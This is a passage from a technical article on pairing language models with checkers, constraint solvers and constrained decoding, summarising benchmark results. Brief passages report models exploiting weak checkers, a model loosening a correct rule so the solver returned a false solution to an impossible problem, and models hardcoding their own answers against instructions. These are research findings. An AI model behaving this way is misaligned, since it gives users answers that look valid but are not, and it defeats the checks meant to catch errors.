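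As with a solver, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates the theorem wrongly, the proof assistant may accept a correct proof of a different theorem. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, but this is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

A checked proof doesn't show how the AI found it. A company might have checked thousands of attempts with the proof assistant, or a model might have found the argument in ordinary language and then translated it into formal language. Only the first would be large-scale generate-and-test, though the proof would be equally valid either way.

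Two earlier systems from Google DeepMind have documented generate-and-test loops. In FunSearch, a language model proposed programs as solutions, and an external evaluator scored them. In AlphaGeometry, a language model worked with a symbolic program to prove geometry theorems. Kambhampati and colleagues count both systems as relatives of LLM-Modulo. Gundawar and colleagues list AlphaGeometry among the systems that pair a model with a solver. Either label is defensible for AlphaGeometry, since the language model suggested additions to the diagram and the symbolic program did the deductions.

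### Rules without a sound checker

The main objection to generate-and-test is that many rules people care about have no sound checker. No program can establish that an essay is persuasive or that a family will enjoy its holiday. Kambhampati accepts this, and adds that the lack of a checker makes a model's judgement seem better than it is, because nobody can easily prove the model wrong. Cai and colleagues warn that a model can also exploit weaknesses in a checker.

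Part of the reply is that such a request often contains exact rules too, such as the holiday's budget. Like NSVIF, LLM-Modulo separates these hard rules from matters of style, which a language model may judge, so the guarantee covers only the hard rules.

A checker that makes mistakes can also be useful. Suppose that a share p of all answers is right, and that the checker accepts a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

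p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · f)

This is higher than p whenever a is greater than f, so the checker only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

In the retail tasks in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), agents completed 92 of 229 runs correctly (40%). A checker at the end of each run rejected 83 of the 137 wrong results and 16 of the 92 correct ones. Of the 130 results that passed, 76 were correct (58%). In a smaller set of airline tasks, the checker rejected 61% of the wrong results but also 41% of the correct ones, so the share of correct results rose only from 29% overall to 38% among those that passed.

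Better use of language models as judges may improve these figures. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible score, not just the score it writes, repeats the evaluation, and splits the task into separate criteria. The method reached 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and 73.3% on MedAgentBench, a test for medical agents.

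None of this makes a partial checker sound. In the retail tasks, 54 of the 130 results that passed were still wrong.

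## Constraint solving: giving the problem to a solver

In a generate-and-test loop, the program can judge an answer only after the model has written it, and failed attempts by a language model never prove that the task is impossible. Constraint solving removes both limitations. The user states the conditions, and a solver returns either an answer that satisfies all of them or a proof that none exists. The user doesn't have to work out how to find the answer or decide how many attempts to allow. If the rules are exact and the user can state them all, constraint solving offers more than either of the other two methods.

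### Three talks without a guess

A solver takes the scheduling problem as three variables (A, B and C), a domain of four slots for each, and three constraints (A < B, B < C and A ≠ 1). During propagation, the solver applies the constraints in turn.

| Constraint | Reasoning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A ≠ 1 | A loses slot 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
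| A < B | A is at least 2 and B at most 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B < C | B is at least 3, so C must be 4 and B must be 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A < B again | B is 3, so A must be 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The solver returns to A < B because B's domain has shrunk since it last applied that constraint. It stops when no constraint can remove any more values. Here each domain has one value left, which gives the schedule 2, 3, 4 without guessing. Since the solver removed only values that could not belong to any solution, these steps also prove that this is the only schedule.

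### Proving that no schedule exists

Suppose the organiser now bans C from slot 4. Propagation again leaves B with slots 3 and 4, so C needs a slot later than 3, but the only one is slot 4, which the new rule forbids. C's domain is empty, which proves that the request is impossible. A retry loop with the same four rules would run until it reached its limit, without proving that the request is impossible.

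The solver can also identify which rules conflict. An unsatisfiable core is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, and it is minimal if removing any one of them resolves the conflict. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a simple way to find a minimal core. A program leaves out one constraint and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest still conflict, the program discards that constraint. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. It repeats this test for each remaining constraint, so a problem with m constraints needs at most m runs.

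For example, suppose the organiser's request also includes a talk D that may not take slot 2. Leaving out this rule doesn't help, so the program discards it. The other four rules, which are the two ordering rules and the two bans, form the core because leaving out any one of them makes a schedule possible. If the organiser lifts the ban on A, for instance, the talks can take slots 1, 2 and 3. A larger request may contain several separate conflicts, each of which the organiser would have to resolve.

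### Backtracking, thrashing and learning

Propagation often stops while some domains still have several values. Suppose talks X, Y and Z must all take different slots, but only slots 1 and 2 are open. If the solver has a separate constraint for each pair of talks, it can't remove any values, because any two talks can still fit. It has to guess, so it puts X in slot 1, which forces both Y and Z into slot 2, where they clash. The solver then backtracks and tries X in slot 2. This fails in the same way, which proves that the three talks don't fit.

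Backtracking can waste a lot of time if the solver makes unrelated choices first. Suppose it has already placed ten other talks, each with four possible slots, when it reaches X. A simple search responds to the clash by moving the tenth talk, which isn't involved in it, and then tries X, Y and Z again. It may go through all 4¹⁰ arrangements of the ten talks, more than a million, and fail every time for the same reason. This repeated failure is called thrashing, and the repeated dead ends in Mackworth's alphabet puzzle were a small case of it.

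Many modern solvers avoid thrashing by learning from each failure. The solver traces a clash back to the choices that caused it and adds a constraint that forbids that combination. In the example, the first clash depends only on X being in slot 1, so the solver records X ≠ 1. X must then take slot 2, which leads to a second clash. This one doesn't depend on any choice, so the solver can stop without moving the ten other talks. A learned constraint follows from the original ones, so it never excludes a solution. Shi, Liu and colleagues note in *ConstraintLLM* (2025) that solvers using this technique can efficiently handle problems with millions of true-or-false variables.

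### Three kinds of solver

Finite-domain solvers keep a list of possible values for each variable, as in these examples. They also offer global constraints, which cover many variables at once. With a single all-different constraint on X, Y and Z, a solver can compare the three talks with the two slots and reject the problem without guessing. The way someone writes a problem therefore affects how fast a solver can handle it.

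SAT solvers accept only variables that are true or false. The three-talk problem needs twelve, one for each statement such as "A is in slot 1". The ordering rules become a list of forbidden pairs, such as "A is in slot 3" and "B is in slot 2". Writing this list by hand is tedious, so a program usually does the conversion.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a SAT solver with components for subjects such as arithmetic. A user can write A < B directly, and the variables can range over all integers or real numbers. NSVIF used an SMT solver, Z3, to combine its verdicts.

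Some rules are easy to check but hard to solve. One example in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) is the palindrome, a text that reads the same in both directions. SMT solvers handle this rule badly because it covers every position in a text of unknown length, but a short Python program can test any given text. The Python program can't prove that no suitable text exists. An SMT solver can prove this for another of the paper's examples, an email address that must have exactly one @ sign, end in a full stop and have no full stop after the @. Chen and colleagues therefore use Python or an SMT solver to test a proposed text, but only the SMT solver to confirm that the requirements conflict.

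### How long solving takes

Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. But propagation and learning often eliminate most of the possible arrangements, so solvers can solve many large problems quickly.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Z3 to plan trips from a database of 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay. Z3 produced a plan for 179 of 180 requests and took 38 seconds on average. The whole process took about four minutes per request, mostly because the language model was slow to write the constraints. Across 1,180 requests, 1.3% reached the 30-minute time limit.

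A solver can time out whether or not a solution exists, so a program has to distinguish a time-out from a proof that there is no solution. Such a proof can take longer than finding a solution. Sarkar used only solvable problems for the largest tests, which had 60 to 120 variables, because at that size the solver could find a solution quickly but could not quickly prove that none existed.

### Leaving only the translation to the model

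Formalising a problem used to require a specialist. In 2023, several research groups built systems in which a language model formalised the problem and a solver searched for a solution. According to Sarkar, one of these systems, Logic-LM, translated a problem into one of several logical languages and ran the matching solver. If the solver reported an error, the model received the message and tried again. Another, SatLM, wrote constraints for an SMT solver.

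*MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) lets a model formalise a problem during a conversation by adding, replacing or deleting one constraint at a time. The program accepts each edit only if the result is well formed. The user can see the constraints as they are built and change the request along the way. Szeider tried the system on a range of problems but did not run a rigorous benchmark.

ConstraintLLM gives the model worked examples that need the same types of constraint as the new problem, even if the subject is different. For a nurses' roster, the worked example could be a factory schedule. Shi and colleagues tested it on 140 industrial problems with an average of 240 constraints and 101 variables. It solved 51.3% with a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task, and 57.8% with the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On logic puzzles with about five constraints each, both models scored 100%.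 Some of the industrial failures may have been time-outs, since the solver had only 20 seconds per test.

In *ASTOR* (2026), Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw have the model describe the problem in a small formal language for optimisation, which an ordinary program converts into solver code. The language covers preferences as well as strict rules. Some requests rank preferences by importance, while others weight them so the solver can trade one against another. On 355 such problems, most of them run with Gemini 3.7 Flash, ASTOR reached the correct optimum 88.5% of the time. The same models reached it 83.7% of the time when they wrote solver code directly, and 52.7% when they answered without a solver.

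A solver helps when the search is large, as in this test's 15 nurse-rostering problems. Without one, the model broke a strict rule or produced no roster in 13 cases, and its other two rosters had 407 and 897 more penalty points than the best possible roster. When the same model wrote solver code, nine rosters were optimal and the other six were within two points of optimal.

### Travel Planner with a solver

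Hao and colleagues tested their system on the Travel Planner benchmark, where retry loops such as LLM-Modulo had raised o1-preview's success rate to 65%.

1. The model turns the request into a list of steps in plain English, such as setting a variable for each journey and requiring the first journey to be on the first day.
2. It turns each step into Python code that looks up data and adds constraints to Z3.
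3. Z3 searches for a plan that satisfies all the constraints.
4. If there is none, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core. The model looks up relevant data and suggests a change to the request.
5. If the user agrees, the model updates the code and runs Z3 again.

| Method | Success on 180 requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.4% |
| o1-preview alone | 10.0% |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% |
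| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3% |

On a further 1,000 requests, Claude 3 Opus with Z3 succeeded 93.9% of the time. GPT-4 did far better with a solver than the stronger o1-preview did with retries. But the comparison favours the solver, because people had done much of the formalisation in advance. The prompts contained three requests with hand-written steps, and code for almost every kind of step. Hao and colleagues also included Travel Planner's unstated rules among their constraints, whereas a model in a retry loop had to infer them from feedback.

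The method transfers to some extent. With one travel example and a short description of each new task, GPT-4o and Z3 found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases on four other kinds of problem, including planning warehouse routes and dividing work between robots.

Hao and colleagues also tested 51 impossible travel requests with simulated users, most of whom refused to change one thing, such as the budget. In one example, the core showed that the first journey had no valid flight. The model confirmed this by checking flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, then searched for other destinations and suggested one. On the 39 international requests, the system reached a feasible plan within ten rounds in 78.6% of cases on average. This fell to 63.7% when the model wasn't given the core, and to 25.2% when it had to suggest changes without a solver to test them. The plans meet a revised request,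 so their value depends on whether a real user would accept the revision.

### Is the solver worth the trouble?

For small problems, a model that reasons step by step may not need a solver. Sarkar compared the two approaches on 77 problems, such as seating plans, timetables and duty rosters. Fourteen had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. The solver, clingo, reads a rule language called Answer Set Programming. All the results in the table are for Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model.

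| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 98.7% |
| Solver, first formalisation | 84.4% |
| Solver, repairs guided by error messages | 88.3% |
| Solver, repairs guided by unsatisfiable cores | 89.6% |

The first formalisation was correct for every problem in six of the seven categories. All the failures were duty rosters, where the constraints involve counting the workers on each shift and the shifts each worker has in a week. The model got none of these right at first and only a third after repairs. Sarkar concludes that a solver is worth using on problems of this size for the proof it provides, not for higher accuracy. The nurse roster results in ASTOR suggest that accuracy is also a reason to use one when a problem is large and the task is to find the best answer.

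However, a repair loop can discard the solver's proof that a problem has no solution. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a different open model, Sarkar's system returned false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when the model's only feedback was the solver's message. In one case, four regions all bordered one another, so three colours were too few to give every neighbour a different colour. Told only that there was no answer, the model weakened the rule about neighbours, and the solver then returned a map in which two neighbours had the same colour.

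When the feedback named the conflicting constraints, the model returned a false solution to only one of the 14. In the map example, it identified the rule about neighbours as correct and left it unchanged. The core may not explain all of the improvement, because this version of the feedback also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the request was truly impossible.

Some formalisations need loosening, so forbidding all repairs would block necessary corrections as well as false solutions. In one duty roster, the model had required more staff on the last day than the request did, so the solver found no solution. The core contained that requirement and the six limits on how much each person could work. The model corrected the requirement, and the next run produced a valid roster. *CP-SynC* (2026) addresses the risk of false solutions in its repair prompt, which tells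 the model not to drop required constraints just because the problem seems too restrictive.

### A correct solution to the wrong problem

The main objection to this method is that a solver guarantees only that its answer satisfies the formula, and the formula may not express what the user meant. In one of Hao and colleagues' tasks, the system had to choose a set of blocks with the highest total score. In two of 25 cases, the model omitted the requirement that the blocks be different, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

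A formula can also contain a rule the user never stated, which may make a feasible request look impossible, or it can encode the wrong goal. In a set of 75 problems with ranked preferences, five of ASTOR's six errors arose because the model added cost and preferences into one total. The solver then returned cheaper solutions that left preferences unmet, although the request had put preferences first.

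Several studies have measured how often formalisation succeeds. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) tested it on conditions about programs. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate university-level mathematical statements into the language of the Lean proof assistant.

| Source | Material | What counted as success | Success rate |
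|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Industrial problems | Correct final solution | 51.3% to 57.8% |
| Goel and colleagues | Problems with preferences | Correct optimal value | 88.5% |
| Goel and colleagues | Problems with strict rules only | Correct optimal value | 81.8% |
| *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* | Conditions about programs | Suitable formula selected | 75.7% to 89.7% |
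| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematical statements | Formula compiles and two model judges accept it | 57.7% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a wrong formula can reach the correct optimal value by luck and a judge can reject a correct formula. Zhang and colleagues' own system produced formulas that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. When the researchers reviewed 54 rejections for two of the models they tested, they found that only four were translation errors. Still, if one formula in ten is wrong, the whole system is unreliable even when the solver handles every formula correctly.

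The model may also try to solve the problem itself instead of leaving that to the solver. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked three open reasoning models to write programs that would solve scheduling and logic problems, and told them not to solve the problems themselves. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the model did some of the solving in its reasoning anyway. Most programs still computed the answer from scratch, but 9% of those that ran relied on the model's own answer in some way.

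In 47 cases, the program just printed an answer that the model had already worked out. Most of these were ordinary Python programs with no separate solver. When the model's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the programs that computed the answer independently were right. Warnings in the prompt reduced this practice by only about a quarter. Replacing names and times with placeholders, which the program filled in when it ran, removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy, because the model never saw the values it would have needed to print.

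### Testing the formula

A program can test a formula the way it would test code, by trying it on examples. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) calls its version of this Semantic Self-Verification. In one of its problems, from a law school admission test, one rule is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might wrongly translate this rule to mean that there is *some* type of machine that they don't both repair.

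For each constraint, the model produces one example that should be allowed and one that should not. In the allowed example, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, while in the forbidden one they both repair televisions. The solver checks each example against the constraint. The faulty constraint permits both examples, because the two technicians could both repair televisions without both repairing radios, so the program finds the error without knowing the correct formula. It can give the failed example to the model, which may then change "some type" to "every type".

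On 230 law school questions, the method answered 71.3% correctly with GPT-4, compared with 43.0% for Logic-LM. A version without the repairs and repeated sampling scored 55.7%, so part of the improvement came from a better way of writing the code. Only 21.7% of the answers passed all the tests, but every one of those was correct once the researchers had fixed errors in the answer key. On an easier set of logic problems, 75.2% of answers passed, again with no errors after corrections. A user could accept the answers that pass and check only the rest.

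Two examples per constraint can still miss a mistake. With the weaker GPT-3.5, one formula treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example involved a person who was one but not the other. In another case, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as its opposite in both the formula and the example, so the two matched. A missing rule is harder to catch, because the program takes its list of constraints from the formula. If the model leaves out the ban on slot 1, it won't generate an example to test that ban.

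Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate the formula back into English and have the model turn that English into a second formula. Z3 then searches for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If there is none, they are equivalent. The researchers tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas still disagreed after attempts at repair, a separate language model found that the English version had strayed from the original rule 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as when they agreed. But the two formulas can agree and still both be wrong. If the first formula omits the ban on slot 1, a faithful English translation omits it too, and so does the second formula. Someone has to compare the English version with the original request to notice the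 omission.

Checking the result is often easier than checking the whole formula. In MCP-Solver's automated test setup, a second model compares each solution with the original request, so it can catch a violation of the ban on slot 1 even if the formula omits that ban. For exact rules, an ordinary program can do this check more reliably, as an assertion that runs after the solver.

If the solver reports that a request is impossible, the second model checks instead that every constraint in the formula came from the request. If the solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, the model needs to check only the constraints in that core. A forgotten rule can't invalidate the proof, because adding rules never makes an impossible request possible. To trust the proof that the talks don't fit, the organiser needs to confirm only the four conflicting rules and the number of slots.

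## Applying constraints while the text is being written

A solver can schedule talks or choose flights, but it can't write a readable sentence, because nobody knows how to state readability as constraints. A language model can write one but may break the rules. When the output is a database query, a data record or a subtitle of fixed length, a program can combine the two by applying the constraints after each word or token the model writes. The program can then rule out continuations that would break a rule before the model writes them, instead of discarding a finished draft.

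### Blocking tokens

The most common way to apply constraints during writing is constrained decoding. The programmer supplies a grammar, which defines the well-formed texts, or a schema, which lists a record's fields and their types. The program then changes how it draws each token.

1. A parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens may come next.
2. The model computes its usual probabilities for all tokens.
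3. The program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
4. It draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It allows the model to end the text only when the text is complete.

Suppose a model writes the slots for talks A, B and C in that order. The program blocks slot 1 for A. If the parser checks only for immediate violations, the model may still write 3 for A and 4 for B, which leaves no slot for C. The program is then stuck, because ordinary generation never changes earlier text. A better parser also checks whether the text can still be completed, so it blocks 3 and 4 for A and leaves only 2. Parsers can do this quickly for the grammars of programming languages and data formats. For an arbitrary rule, this check can be as hard as solving the whole problem.

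*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding engines on thousands of real schemas for JSON, a common format for data records. The table gives results for medium-sized schemas, which have 30 to 100 fields.

| Engine | Schemas accepted | Valid output, all schemas | Valid output, accepted schemas | Median time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 38% | 38% | 16.7 ms |
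| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% | 7.6 ms |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% | 29.1 ms |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% | tested separately |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% | 46.6 ms |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% | not tested |

Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary generation. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, Guidance inserts it without running the model. Other engines spent more time checking than they saved, and Outlines also needed about eight seconds to prepare each schema. In a separate test on different software, XGrammar took about 66 ms per token and Guidance 44 ms.

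None of the engines produced valid output every time, though a method that blocks every invalid token should. Some exceeded the test's limits of 40 seconds to prepare a schema and 40 more to generate the output. Others did not enforce the whole schema. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas but nearly always enforced those it accepted. The engines have changed since these tests, but a programmer should still check the finished record with an assertion.

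The models in the table were small. The open engines used a Llama model with one billion parameters for the validity tests and one with eight billion for the timings, while OpenAI's engine used the company's own model. Larger models produce valid JSON far more often without constraints.

### How blocking distorts the output

Blocking tokens changes which valid texts the model tends to write. Suppose a model begins a text with *a* 90% of the time and with *b* 10% of the time. Without blocking, 1% of the texts that begin with *a* would be valid, as would all of those that begin with *b*.

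| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share with blocking | Share among the model's own valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 90% | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| *b* | 10% | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Both first tokens are allowed, so the program leaves their probabilities unchanged. After *a*, it forces the model into one of the rare valid endings. As a result, 90% of the texts begin with *a*. But the model on its own would write a valid *a*-text only 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.01) and a valid *b*-text 10% of the time (0.1 × 1), so about 92% of its valid texts (0.1 / 0.109) would begin with *b*.

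The correct probability of a token is proportional to a product:

p(token) × P(valid ending | token)

Blocking replaces the second factor with 1 for every allowed token. This causes no distortion if the factor is the same for all of them. For example, if valid endings were equally rare after *a* and *b*, the 90% share for *a* would be correct. The distortion is also small if the model almost always obeys the rule.

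*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, while one that starts with 1 may continue in any way, so there are 17 valid strings. If the model considers all digits equally likely, each valid string should appear one time in 17, but with blocking, half of all outputs are 00000.

In ordinary language, this can produce an ending that makes no sense. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The program then blocks the rest of "mortgage", and the model has to continue after a word that doesn't exist.

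### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model writes complete texts without blocking and the program discards the invalid ones. This is generate-and-test with fresh samples, and it gives *b* its correct share of 92%. In the example, the model needs about nine draws per valid text on average (1 / 0.109). *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of draws has no guaranteed limit. If one text in 10,000 is valid, the average is 10,000 draws.

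Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to produce the same shares with fewer draws. An early method, ASAp, records each invalid text it encounters and subtracts that text's probability from later draws. After enough failures, its estimates reflect how rarely *a* leads to a valid text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down if there are many, because it has to encounter each one. ASAp's early outputs also remain biased.

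*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that uses each failure to rule out more invalid texts than an older method does. In the paper's example, the model must write sums such as 1+0+1, using only the digits 0 and 1. If it writes 0++, the older method bans all texts that begin with 0++, which removes 9% of the model's total probability. CARS also bans every token that would have been invalid at an earlier position, such as a plus sign or a 2 at the start, and removes 63%. It removes only invalid texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the valid ones unchanged, so from the first sample its outputs exactly follow the model's distribution over valid texts.

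Lipkin and colleagues instead write several texts in parallel. At each step, their method estimates how much of the model's probability falls on allowed tokens. Suppose nine of ten texts begin with *a* and one with *b*, and the rule takes effect at the second token. The allowed share is 1% after *a* and 100% after *b*, so each *a*-text gets a weight of 0.01 and the *b*-text a weight of 1. The method then copies texts in proportion to their weights, which gives *b* an expected share of 1 / 1.09, or 92%. This is only an approximation, because if each text has a 90% chance of beginning with *a*, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten do, and copying then can't produce a text that begins with *b*.

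The method also saves checking time. A vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, and testing all of them is slow unless the rule has a convenient form such as a grammar. Lipkin and colleagues' method draws one token, tests it, and draws again if it fails. The better the model already follows the rule, the fewer tests this takes.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* proposes another approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts with a valid text and repeatedly rewrites part of it. It keeps or discards each change at random, with odds that cancel the distortion over many steps.

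Parys and colleagues compared these methods by having a Llama model with eight billion parameters turn 1,034 questions into queries in SQL, a database language. The grammar enforced SQL's syntax.

| Method | Correct queries | Texts generated per query |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking tokens | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Parallel texts (Lipkin and colleagues) | 56.7% | 10.00 |
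| MCMC | 56.9% | 10.00 |

Blocking tokens lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, although every method enforced the same grammar. Plain rejection sampling was practical here because about half of the model's queries were already valid. On a harder task, writing XML files to test a program, it failed to produce 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts, while CARS did so in 440. The CARS files were also more varied, so they exercised 7,985 lines of the tested program, compared with 7,115 for files made by blocking tokens.

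CARS works poorly when violations appear late in the text. If a rule requires a certain token in the twentieth position, the model can break it after many different beginnings, so each failure rules out very little. In one SQL task, with two of the models, none of the exact methods found 100 valid texts within 2,000 attempts.

Another option is to learn the correction in advance. Özgü and colleagues train a small model called SHIM to predict the missing factor in the formula, the chance of a valid ending, from the parser's current state and the candidate token. In the example with *a* and *b*, SHIM's predictions would be near 0.01 and 1. SHIM needs 1,000 sample texts for each grammar and at most five minutes of training. On 14 grammars for a logic task, it brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than blocking did, by a standard measure of the difference between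 distributions.

The fastest full version of SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for blocking and 16.6 for ASAp. It may have been faster than blocking because it avoided beginnings that force a long ending. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes for one query, while SHIM took three to four seconds. SHIM is only an estimate, though, and on one of four SQL queries plain blocking stayed closer to the correct distribution.

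*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to fit the grammar, so that blocking disallowed tokens changes its output less. The training reward measures how likely the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over always taking the most probable allowed token, with no extra computation when the model runs. On two of the tasks, it matched or outperformed sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

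### Do required formats harm reasoning?

Some researchers have found that models give worse answers when they have to write in a format such as JSON, and have blamed the blocking of tokens. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of blocking tokens from the effect of asking for the format. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and logic, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats.

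| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | no format required |
| Prompt asks for a format | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Prompt asks for a format and the program blocks tokens | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Asking for the format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and blocking lowered them by another 1.6. Perfectly correcting for distortion could therefore recover only the 1.6 points. One likely reason for the 4.2-point loss is that models wrote less. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to turn from right to wrong where the length changed most.

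Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that blocking slightly improved reasoning. With Guidance, a Llama model's score rose from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics problems and by about three points on two other tasks. The two results can be reconciled, because blocking changed scores by only a few points in both studies, and most of the harm that Lee and colleagues measured came from the prompt.

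Letting the model finish reasoning before it starts formatting recovers most of the lost accuracy. When the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in only two. Hidden reasoning before a single formatted answer raised accuracy more on average (9.2 points versus 6.8), but significantly lowered it in 11 comparisons. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about mathematical problems. Models with spare capacity coped with the format, while weaker ones lost a lot of accuracy, and performance recovered when the models could reason freely first. The paper did not test blocking tokens.

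Newer commercial models show little or no loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average when asked for a format, and better still when the program enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON well, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when the program enforced XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output covered only JSON.

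Large models can also fail when constrained to JSON. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing the format helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Repairs then raised the model's accuracy to 100%. The choice of engine also affects accuracy. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) explains that JSON schemas do not specify where spaces may go, so engines make different choices, and models are sensitive to them. With the same Gemma model and the same schemas, accuracy ranged from 73% to 80% across engines.

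The evidence therefore doesn't support a general warning against required formats. The risk seems small for a recent model that reasons before it writes JSON. Programmers who use a small open model or an unusual format should compare answers with and without enforcement.

### GenCP: a solver that can go back

Constrained decoding can't undo a token that leads to a dead end. *Combining Constraint Programming Reasoning with Large Language Model Predictions* (Régin, De Maria and Bonlarron, 2024) presents GenCP, which adds the backtracking of a constraint solver. GenCP treats each word of the sentence as a variable. Using a whole dictionary as each variable's domain would make the search far too large, so the language model supplies a short domain for each word when the solver reaches it.

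1. The program creates a variable for the next word.
2. It sends the sentence so far to the model, which returns its most probable next words, for example 50 of them. These become the domain.
3. The solver removes words that break a constraint, such as those that would make the sentence too long.
4. It chooses one of the remaining words. If the sentence is not finished, the program returns to the first step.
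5. If no word remains, the solver backtracks to an earlier word and tries another value.

In a small example, the task is to write a sentence without the letter *e*. After "A", the model suggests "man", "house" and "boy". The solver removes "house" and tries "boy", but finds no usable word to follow "A boy". It goes back and tries "man". The model now suggests "drinks", "and" and "helps", the solver removes "helps", and the search continues.

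Régin and colleagues also tested ways to write a sentence of exactly 82 characters. Five commercial models of the time, given a plain instruction, succeeded in two of 50 attempts. Beam search, which extends the most probable partial sentences in parallel, took 1,123 seconds to produce one valid sentence and 109 invalid ones when it kept 50 partial sentences at a time. GenCP, using a small Llama model on a laptop, found a valid sentence in 47 seconds after 13 backtracks. The comparison with prompting is now dated, because a current model with a programming tool can count the characters in its draft and correct it.

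GenCP met every constraint in these tests, but some sentences made little sense. One task fixed the positions of three words in a ten-word sentence, and GenCP produced "The most soft and comfortable of beach wear is math." The search continues until it finds a sentence that meets the constraints, even if it has to use words to which the model assigns low probability. Régin and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting or beam search was still adequate for tasks with required keywords.

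The researchers also say that GenCP can find every solution, but this is true only within the domains that the model supplies. If the program requests 50 suggestions and the right word is the fifty-first, the solver never receives it. So when GenCP finds no sentence, this does not prove that none exists, as it would if the domains were complete.

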